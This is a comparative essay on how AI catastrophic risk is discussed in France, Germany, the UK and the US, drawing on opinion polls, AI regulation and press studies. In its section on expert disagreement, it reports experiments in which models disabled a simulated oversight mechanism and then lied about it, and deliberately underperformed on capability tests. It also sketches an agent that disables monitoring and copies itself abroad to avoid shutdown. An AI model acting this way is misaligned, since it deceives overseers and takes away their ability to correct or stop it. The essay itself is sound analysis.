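# Why AI Catastrophic Risk Is Debated Differently in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States

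## The risks in dispute and the four countries compared

Some researchers, company heads and politicians believe that artificial intelligence could kill huge numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Others think these outcomes are so unlikely that discussing them distracts from the harm AI does today. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe, and more recently a British prime minister has too. French officials, companies and prominent scientists have been more dismissive, even though recent polls put French fear of extinction from AI close to the American level. Germany has the same AI law as France but no AI company of the same standing, so it is a useful test of explanations that seem to fit France.

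### What the terms mean

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems that act against human intentions. In a case of misuse, a small group with little training might use an AI model to plan how to make a dangerous virus, correct mistakes along the way, and start a pandemic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that AI systems can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

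Existential risks are catastrophic risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. An existential scenario might begin with governments and companies giving control of armies, power grids and factories to AI systems whose goals turn out to conflict with human survival. By the time people noticed, they would be unable to take back control.

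Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) running a company's servers might disable the monitoring software and copy itself to rented machines abroad, so that engineers trying to switch it off cannot find all the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both AI systems undermining control and people passively giving it up, while Bengio and colleagues concentrate on AI systems undermining it. This difference matters when comparing countries, because someone who finds the idea of AI systems resisting control absurd may still worry about a society that delegates too many decisions.

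Present harms are those AI already causes, such as deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and job loss. A typical case is a teenager whose classmates run her photograph through a "nudification" app and pass the result around the school. Bengio and colleagues describe such harms as well documented, though data on how common they are remain poor. There is no sharp line between present harms and catastrophe. A cyberattack on one government department is a present harm, but a successful attack on a country's electricity supply in winter could kill thousands.

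### Why informed people disagree

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could escape control only if they had the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Much of the expert disagreement is about how likely each of these is.

The argument for worry starts with training, because developers cannot fully predict what AI models will learn from examples and rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The researchers had not intended to teach it that goal and could not see it until they moved the coin. The second step is what theorists call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, by gathering resources and avoiding being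 switched off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction even if nobody designed it to.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. If models can tell when they are being tested, safety tests become less informative. Those who worry about this risk add that such a mistake might be impossible to undo, so waiting for conclusive proof could mean waiting too long.

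Doubters reply that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. They also question the experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure and how far its results would apply to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability. No study did well on real-world relevance. They found that the evidence weighed slightly against the claim that models know they are models under test, since a model may simply repeat facts about itself that it memorised in training. Bengio and colleagues disagree and report that models now regularly identify when they are being tested.

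The modest verdict from Uuk and colleagues carries some weight because three of the six, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They also point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would itself be dangerous, so good evidence may never exist. They looked only at systems available up to mid-2025. The finding by Bengio and colleagues that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control rests on evidence from before December 2025 and has quickly become dated. A year later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

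Another objection concerns where the warnings come from. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the liberal Free Democrats, traces them to a network of organisations funded by a few billionaires. Most of the donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The foundation argues that the resulting panic distracts from algorithmic bias and data privacy, and it warns against letting a mainly Anglo-American debate enter Europe unnoticed. Its main example of the network's political influence is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The warnings could be true whoever funded them, but the funding may well explain why people in some countries heard them earlier and more loudly than people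 in others.

### How the subject reached a mass audience

Worries about machines escaping control go back to the founders of computing, among them Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. They became front-page news in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter combined several fears, from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

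The second text was only one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed it. So did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who were building AI at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The German broadcaster DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), quoted the organisers' preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

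The Future of Life Institute later claimed, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute was judging its own work, and ChatGPT also did much to start that conversation. But the two texts, both from American organisations, did set the terms in which journalists in all four countries covered the subject. The best-known figures are still mostly American. *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), a French-language Euronews guide to the people in the dispute, introduces the subject with Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of the American chipmaker Nvidia, who dismisses that fear.

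### The layers of a national debate

The public, the press, experts, companies, government and political parties all take part in a national debate about AI catastrophe. These groups often disagree with one another, and members of the same group can disagree too, so generalizations about what "the French" or "the British" think can be misleading.

Britain in the autumn of 2026 is an example of how a country's position can look different depending on whose statements are sampled. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. The government declined, as Stan (2026) described in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In late November Burnham himself warned of a "dangerous tipping point". The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, then called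 for testing before release to become the norm, and within days the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making it a legal duty.

The layers also help to test explanations. If a deep cultural attitude to technology made the French calmer about AI, the calm should appear at every layer, including in opinion polls. If the interests of a national AI company explained it, executives and ministers should be calm while the public worried as much as people elsewhere. The comparison therefore has to identify the layer at which each country differs from the others, and polls already suggest that in France it is not the public.

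### The four countries in late 2026

**The United States** is home to most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and its only close rival is China. Bengio and colleagues list twelve language systems as examples, including three American models, five Chinese ones and one French one, but none from a German company. Congress has passed no general AI law, so the rules for the most capable models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than most campaigners have in mind. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. The federal government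 is less involved in the international discussion than the prominence of American voices would suggest. France, Germany and the United Kingdom are on the published list of governments and organisations that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the United States is not.

**The United Kingdom** has no independent company of that size. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American corporation. Britain does have the AI Security Institute, with more than a hundred technical experts, and it aims to lead on safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

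Britain left the European Union before the EU passed its AI law, and has no equivalent. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go. Britain depends on other countries for frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, and on 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that a British law might end its access to them. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also fear that a new regulator would end the AI Security Institute's early access to American tools. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees, arguing that Parliament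 can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

**France** has Mistral AI, a Paris company whose models are the main European alternative to American and Chinese ones, though they trail the best from both countries. **Germany** has strong research institutes and a large industrial base that uses AI, but no general language model of comparable standing. Aleph Alpha, its best-known contender, stopped competing to build one in 2024. Black Forest Labs, its other prominent start-up, specialises in images.

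Both countries are subject to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, must meet detailed requirements. Uses at the third level have only transparency requirements, and the Act sets no rules for the rest, which are the great majority.

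The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which was heavily lobbied. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this category. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four such risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. European rules therefore already expect developers to assess loss of control, whatever ministers in Paris or Berlin think of it.

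European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, sets out the Act's current timetable. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but in May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The delay therefore affects the part of the Act that deals with present harms such as unfair hiring and credit decisions. Critics who fear that talk of extinction crowds out attention to such harms might point to this, although the official reason was administrative.

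### What four countries can and cannot establish

This comparison covers only four countries, and they differ in many ways at once. France has a national champion in AI (a company the government favours as the country's representative in a strategic industry), a strong central state, and its own philosophical tradition of writing about technology. Any of these might make officials wary of warnings from California, but we cannot tell which ones do from the French case alone.

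Comparing the four countries helps a little. France and Germany share the AI Act, so the Act cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Britain and the United States share a language and many of the same campaigners, but the United States has the AI companies and Britain mostly depends on them. If German officials turned out to be as dismissive as French ones, that would show that officials can be dismissive without a national champion. Such comparisons are better at eliminating explanations than at proving them, and they work badly when several causes act together.

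The four debates also affect one another. The 2023 statements reached all of them within hours, French and German ministers negotiate the same European laws, and British policy depends on what American companies might do. Comparing one country at different times is often more informative than comparing countries, because most of its history and institutions stay the same while one thing changes. Such comparisons also become outdated quickly. For example, Burnham's warning and Reynolds's refusal to legislate came six days apart.

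## What opinion polls show in each country

French officials and companies have been calmer about AI catastrophe than their American counterparts, but the French public has not. Over the same three days in September 2026, pollsters asked people in both countries about the risk of extinction from AI. The shares who saw at least a moderate risk were less than one percentage point apart. In surveys of general attitudes to AI, however, the British and Americans are clearly gloomier than the French and Germans. Both results can be right, because someone who is undecided about whether AI is good for society may still suspect that it could one day kill everyone.

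### The Politico poll of September 2026

The most useful poll for this comparison is one that Public First, a London research company, ran for Politico. Between 13 and 15 September, the company surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, from no risk to "almost certain".

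Levy's *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* (2026) reports that, of 2,094 French adults, 26.6% called the existential risk moderate, 23.5% called it significant and 12.2% thought it almost certain, for a total of 62.3%. Only 6.3% ruled out any danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 American adults, 26% called the risk moderate, 20% significant and 17% almost certain. Press reports described the 63% total as "about two-thirds".

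Loupia (2026) reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* that, of the six publics polled, only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see a real risk of AI destroying humanity. The British and Canadians were therefore somewhere near the French and the Americans.

Public First also asked people to choose between pausing the development of the most advanced AI and continuing for the sake of its benefits. In France, 48.3% chose the pause and 33.4% chose to continue, compared with 48% and 31% in the United States.

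Pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn that their technology could kill humanity mean what they say. About half of Americans thought they did, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. In France, 49.2% thought the warnings were sincere and 25.4% thought they were a marketing stunt, though the latter figure rose to 34.2% among people aged 25 to 34. The idea that warnings of doom are a Californian sales technique is a familiar reason for dismissing them, but overall it was no more popular in France than in the United States.

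The timing of the poll probably pushed the numbers up. The interviews began five days after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and just after the company's head called for a slowdown. Some of the fear may fade as the news does. Timing affects comparisons between countries less, since everyone answered over the same three days, but the American figure would still have risen more if American broadcasters gave the story more time than French ones did.

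### Testing the gap between France and the United States

A poll of 2,000 people is never exact, because a different 2,000 would have answered a little differently. The Express Tribune gives the American margin of error as plus or minus 2.2 points. The standard formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters usually set p at 50%, which gives the widest margin.

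The margin of error on the gap between two polls, which accounts for error in both, is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), with one term for each country. For the share who saw at least a moderate risk, the gap is 0.7 points, smaller than the 2.9-point margin. The table below applies the same calculation to the other answers, using the figures from Levy and The Express Tribune.

| Answer | France (%) | United States (%) | Gap (points) | Margin on the gap (points) |
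|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 62.3 | 63 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Moderate | 26.6 | 26 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Significant | 23.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Almost certain | 12.2 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Pause development | 48.3 | 48 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Continue development | 33.4 | 31 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Warnings are marketing | 25.4 | 26 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The American figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true total could be anywhere from 61.5% to 64.5%. Even at the top of this range, the gap with France would be 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The poll does not establish that the two publics hold identical views, but it makes a gap of much more than five points unlikely.

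Only two answers differ by more than chance would easily produce. Americans were more likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, and the French were more likely to call the risk significant. The two differences nearly cancel out, since 37% of Americans and 35.7% of the French chose one of these two answers. Translation may partly explain the differences. Levy translates "significant" as "important", which in French often just means large, and some French respondents may have found it strong enough to express a fear that would lead an American to choose "almost certain".

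The formula assumes a random sample of the population, but online polling companies recruit panels of volunteers and then weight the answers to match the country by age, sex and other traits. The real margins are therefore wider than those in the table. Even with wider margins, the similarity between France and the United States easily holds, and the difference over "almost certain" probably does too, but the smaller difference over "significant" might not.

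People who volunteer for online surveys may also differ from others in their experience of technology. Telephone surveys are a partial check on this. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used telephone interviews in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as part of a survey of 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. But it covered general attitudes and trust in governments to regulate AI, so there is no telephone figure for fear of extinction to compare with Politico's.

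### Party, sex and age

People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were somewhat more worried than those who voted for Donald Trump. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the share who thought destruction almost certain was the same in both groups. The two groups differed more on what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters.

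Support for a pause differs less between political camps in France than in the United States. Levy reports support from 55.8% of voters for the Nouveau Front populaire (the alliance of left-wing parties formed in 2024), 50.6% of voters for Ensemble (President Macron's centrist alliance) and 48.4% of voters for the far-right Rassemblement national. The gap between left and far right is about seven points, half the gap between Harris and Trump voters. The subgroups are small, and if each French camp had 400 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between two of them would be about seven points. The French left may well be more cautious than the far right, but the gap in this poll would barely exceed that margin.

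Support for a pause in all three groups was above the national figure of 48.3%, so it must be lower among the remaining respondents, who voted for other parties or did not vote. In France, at least, the wish for a pause is not a protest by people outside the political mainstream.

The American division between liberals and conservatives is also recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares American answers from 2023 and 2026. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was still 44% among conservatives. Anyone who attributes American fear of AI to some old feature of American liberalism would have to explain why liberals were no more worried than conservatives in 2023.

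In France the largest differences are between men and women. Asked whether France should accept falling behind in AI to have a safer and more responsible version, 50.3% of men and 31% of women rejected falling behind. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, found men more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of another survey, and suggested as an explanation that women are the targets of most deepfakes and AI-driven harassment. This is plausible, but it does not directly explain views about national competitiveness.

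Levy also quotes Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who sees the results as a classic technology panic in which fear is for now ahead of experience. If he is right, people should worry less as they use AI more. Use could still grow in France, where 22% of respondents never use AI and another 14.2% use it less than a few times a month. But only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, and 55.3% of that age group want a pause, more than in any other. This does not refute Chilson, since young people differ from their elders in many other ways, but it does suggest that familiarity alone will not calm people down.

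### Where the French and the British part

Public opinion also differs by country on whether to accept falling behind for the sake of safer AI. In France, 42.6% of respondents would accept this and 40.2% would not, which is effectively a tie because the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points. In the United Kingdom and Canada, about 53% would accept it.

The French see about as much danger in AI as the British do, but they are less willing to let their country fall behind in the AI race for the sake of safety. The gap in willingness is around ten points, more than three times its margin of error.

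One reason might be that France has an independent AI company, Mistral, and Britain has none of comparable size, so French respondents may feel they have something to lose by waiting. Canada, however, has its own AI companies and is as willing as Britain to wait. Another possibility is that French politicians have spent longer than British ones warning about dependence on foreign technology. The poll results alone are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

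### General attitudes put the countries in a different order

Most international surveys cover whether AI is good or bad for society, whether it will destroy jobs and how people feel about using it, but do not mention extinction. On these questions, answers in the English-speaking countries differ from those elsewhere.

In August 2025 YouGov surveyed four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five Western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more likely to be negative about AI. Across all nine countries, respondents tended to be most positive about AI's effect on healthcare and everyday tasks, and most negative about its effect on jobs, the news media and older people. In most of the nine countries, a majority expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

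The same pattern appeared a year later in a nine-country survey by Mandate, which Dessewffy analyses. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people gave a neutral answer or said "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. Undecided people may therefore be the largest group in much of continental Europe.

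Dessewffy argues that geography matters more than ideology, and that left-wing hostility to AI is a British and American phenomenon that European progressives should not import. The Politico poll supports part of this, since the left-right gap over a pause is about twice as large in the United States as in France. But left-wing voters in France were still the most in favour of a pause. Dessewffy is also arguing for a political strategy, in an outlet that addresses the European left, and has an interest in describing the public that strategy aims to persuade as one that "has not yet decided".

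Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, one of the highest shares among the 25 countries surveyed. Because three pollsters with different samples and questions all place Americans among the more negative publics, that finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

A King's College London (2026) survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over shows British pessimism in more detail. In April, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies and 41% were afraid of AI. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, and 27% thought it would improve their own lives. Even so, 43% agreed that they would use AI in future, while 26% disagreed.

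National surveys like this one are a poor basis for comparing countries. Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026) reports a French poll from June in which two people in three used AI and a majority called it a "menace" (threat). A person can call AI a threat without being afraid of it, so this majority is not directly comparable with the 41% of Britons who are afraid. Comparing them would make the French seem the more frightened nation, contradicting both YouGov and Mandate.

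The difference between present and future also explains why the French can be less negative than Americans and just as worried about extinction. Mandate asked about harm that AI already does, and Public First asked about harm it might do one day. A French respondent who has seen little damage from AI so far has no reason to think that a more advanced version would be safe. American respondents may have more present grievances, such as jobs or deepfakes, without differing from the French about the risk of extinction.

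### Germany: less fear of extinction, strong demand for control

Germans fear extinction from AI less than the French do. Still, Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that nearly half of Germans fear AI could wipe out humanity, and that 92% want an emergency off-switch for all AI systems. Even so, a majority sees AI more as an opportunity than as a risk. Bitkom represents Germany's digital industry and has little to gain from exaggerating such fears, so its figures deserve some trust on this point.

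The Bitkom poll was taken in November, two months after the Politico one, and used a different question, so the two cannot show whether German fear rose or fell during the autumn. In both polls, a large part of the German public was worried about extinction, though that part is smaller than in France.

In September, the Protestant news agency epd also reported that a large majority of Germans supported calls to slow down the development of AI (*Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung*, 2026). The title of the German results from Ipsos's yearly AI Monitor (2026) warns that Germany could fall behind in accepting AI, since most people use it but do not trust it.

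Germans are less fearful than the French, even though Germany has no AI company of the same standing as France's Mistral. This counts against the theory that having a national champion calms the public.

### Why one survey finds 12% and another 62%

The share of people who "fear extinction from AI" varies widely with how pollsters measure it. In YouGov's nine-country survey, only 9% to 16% of people put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction. In the Politico poll a year later, more than 60% of the French saw at least a moderate risk. France was in both surveys, and its results differ by more than 44 points. The gap could come from YouGov's ranking of causes, Politico's graded answers or the year between the polls.

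Ranking threats produces lower figures for AI than rating them. For example, a woman in Lyon who considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic serious threats to humanity, and AI a moderate one, would count towards the 62.3% in the Politico poll. In YouGov's survey, she would use her three choices on the other threats and be counted as not choosing AI. Nuclear war was by far the most popular choice, named by between 53% and 65%, which left fewer choices for AI and the other threats.

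An earlier American survey shows that many people can worry about a risk even when it ranks behind several others. In 2023 YouGov found that 46% of adult citizens were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race (18% very and 28% somewhat concerned). Yet AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction when YouGov ordered them by the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about each.

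Graded answers have the opposite effect. The headline figure of 62.3% includes everyone who chose "moderate", an easy middle option for people who have not thought much about the question. The French figure falls to 35.7% if only "significant" and "almost certain" are counted, and to 12.2%, which is within YouGov's range, if only "almost certain" is counted. All three figures come from the same interviews, and a journalist could honestly report any of them.

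The difference in dates matters least. The best evidence of how quickly opinion moves is YouGov's American polling, where the largest shift was 19 points in three years, among liberals. Even if every public had moved that far in the thirteen months between August 2025 and September 2026, the share putting AI in the top three would have risen to at most 35%. Opinion seems to have soured, and in October *L'IA a gagné les marchés* (Puel, 2026) described a worldwide turn against AI, but that could explain only part of the gap.

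No pollster has asked the same people both questions in the same week, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributes to the 46-point gap. Moving the cut-off from "moderate" to "significant" removes 26.6 points, and forced ranking probably explains most of the rest.

### What changes in wording do to the answers

Some changes of wording make little difference. YouGov carried out the 2023 survey partly to test an earlier one, which asked about extinction after mentioning a proposed pause and people's fears of "profound risks", and seemed to assume that AI could end humanity. YouGov removed the introduction and added an option to say that extinction was impossible, which 10% chose. The share of people who were concerned hardly changed. Another company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

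The choice of answers matters much more. In a September poll in the United States, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the Politico poll the same month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A few months earlier, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). "Concerned", "moderate" and "likely" are different thresholds, and people can be concerned about something improbable, as those who buy fire insurance are.

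Jain also found that only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, which suggests that fear of extinction is a weak predictor of what people will vote about. GZERO Media (2026) reported that when Public First instead asked people in 15 countries in June to look five years ahead, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns.

Extinction is not always people's greatest fear about AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Campaigners would be wrong to count those 73% as believing that machines will escape human control. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which would suit either worry.

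Polls that use the word "pause" are especially easy to misread. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 64% agreed AI is developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings are compatible, because many people want AI to go more slowly without stopping, and they have to choose a side when a question offers only two answers.

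Reports often blur the distinction between a pause and a slowdown. The German article from epd has "Pause" in its headline, but its summary describes support for a slowdown. Someone comparing its figure with the 48% in France or the United States would conclude that Germans are much keener on a halt, when they may have answered a milder question.

### How far the French public is from French officials

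In 2026, OpinionWay conducted another French poll, which offered more choices than Politico's, for CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), a Paris non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. 75% feared a loss of control.

CeSIA, which paid for the OpinionWay poll, has an interest in finding a worried public and could have influenced the choice of questions. But the poll found less support for a pause than Politico's did, even though its figure includes people who only want to slow down sharply. The likely reason is that OpinionWay offered options between the two extremes, and half of its respondents chose neither extreme. Likewise, a third of French respondents were willing to "continue" in Politico's poll, but only 8% wanted to "accelerate" in OpinionWay's. French ministers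 have often expressed enthusiasm for speed, but very few voters share it.

It is also unsurprising that the figure for loss of control is higher than the 62.3% for extinction. People can lose control of AI without anyone dying, so someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still fear a loss of control.

The same gap seems to exist on regulation. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where Macron said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", YouGov asked people in seven EU countries, including France and Germany, whether effective regulation or encouraging development mattered more. Between 55% and 73% in each country put regulation first, so most French respondents favoured the opposite of what their president was recommending. The survey came long before the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings did not cause the disagreement.

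In the Politico poll, 50.6% of people who had voted for Macron's alliance wanted to pause the most advanced models, slightly more than in the country as a whole. French officials are evidently not reflecting their supporters' views when they play down the risk. Their reasons must come from what they know, want or hear from the people around them.

French officials and the public are closer on competition, though. French people divide almost evenly over whether to let their country fall behind for the sake of safety, and half of French men oppose it. If a minister says that France must not lose the race, about as many French people would agree as disagree. In Britain, a majority would disagree with the same argument.

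## How newspapers and broadcasters report the risk

Few people read research on AI catastrophe, so most of what the public knows about it comes from journalists or from other people's posts. The evidence gives little support to the idea that the French and American debates diverged because French journalists presented the same warnings as hype while American ones took them seriously. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, outlets in all four countries reported it by the next day, and sceptical commentary followed in France, Britain and the United States.

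### From an event to an issue

Editors decide which events count as news. A resignation has a date, a person and a quarrel, while a technical paper about models deceiving their testers usually has none of these. Reporters then choose whom to call for comment, which largely determines which aspect of the story they present as the important one.

If a company announced that its new model had helped testers plan a cyberattack, a business reporter might call an investor and write about the company's share price. A political reporter might call a minister and write about dependence on American technology, while a science reporter might call a safety researcher and write about loss of control. All three articles could be accurate, but someone who read only the political one would conclude that the issue was sovereignty.

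Coverage usually influences which questions people consider more than how they answer them. Someone who reads a column mocking the idea that AI could cause human extinction also learns that some experts believe it, and may side with the experts.

### What French newspapers covered before ChatGPT

In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (2025), Tsimpoukis analysed 13,795 articles about AI published in nine French national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022, along with 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. Software split the texts into short segments and grouped those in which the same words often appeared together, and Tsimpoukis treated each group as a frame. For example, segments that often combined "Macron", "strategy" and "start-up" would point to a frame about national policy. Another program identified people and organisations that newspapers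 often mentioned together.

Warnings about AI entered the French news in 2015, when over a hundred well-known people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. The letter led to many articles, so French newspapers did not routinely ignore warnings from the English-speaking world.

Government and business soon took up much more of the coverage. The number of articles jumped in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Between 2016 and 2019, government announcements, AI conferences and funding for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press material. The world economy and the big American and Chinese technology companies accounted for another 18%.

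The names in the articles fell into four main clusters: the technology giants, French and EU politicians, car manufacturers, and the defence and aerospace industry. The only other cluster was small and contained the communist-leaning newspaper L'Humanité, the Communist Party, the trade union CGT and the national ethics committee. Tsimpoukis concludes that companies and the state largely decided when AI was news and what the news was about, citing the communication scholar Robert Entman's description of a news frame as "the imprint of power".

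The choice of newspapers probably exaggerates this result. Half of the articles came from Les Échos and La Tribune, business dailies, which focus on companies, while less than 2% came from L'Humanité. Counting names also shows who was in the news but not whether the journalist agreed with them, so an article attacking Google adds to Google's total just as a flattering one does.

Critical coverage grew after 2019, when Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival. From 2020 the newspapers divided by political leaning. L'Humanité, Libération, Le Monde and La Croix wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while Les Échos, Le Figaro and La Tribune wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy. French journalists on the left were therefore already criticising AI over the power of companies and the police before the extinction debate reached a mass audience.

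The study ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how French newspapers have covered extinction since.

### Research on the other three countries

Industry also influences news coverage of AI outside France. Tsimpoukis cites a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, which found that industry announcements dominated British coverage of AI, and cites similar findings for the Netherlands. Other researchers found that American newspapers, like French ones, covered facial recognition differently depending on their politics. Tsimpoukis discusses no study of German newspapers.

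These studies used different methods and covered different periods, and most predate the warnings of 2023. No study appears to measure how often, or in what tone, the press in all four countries covers the risk of extinction. If British and French newspapers both gave companies the most space, that emphasis alone cannot explain why British politicians came to talk about catastrophe more readily than French ones.

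### One resignation in four countries

Following a single event through several countries allows a rough comparison. A handful of articles can illustrate how journalists worked but cannot represent a national press. The outlets compared here also differ in standing, since most of the French ones are technology sites, while the American and German ones include large broadcasters. Le Monde, the Frankfurter Allgemeine or the Guardian may have treated the story differently.

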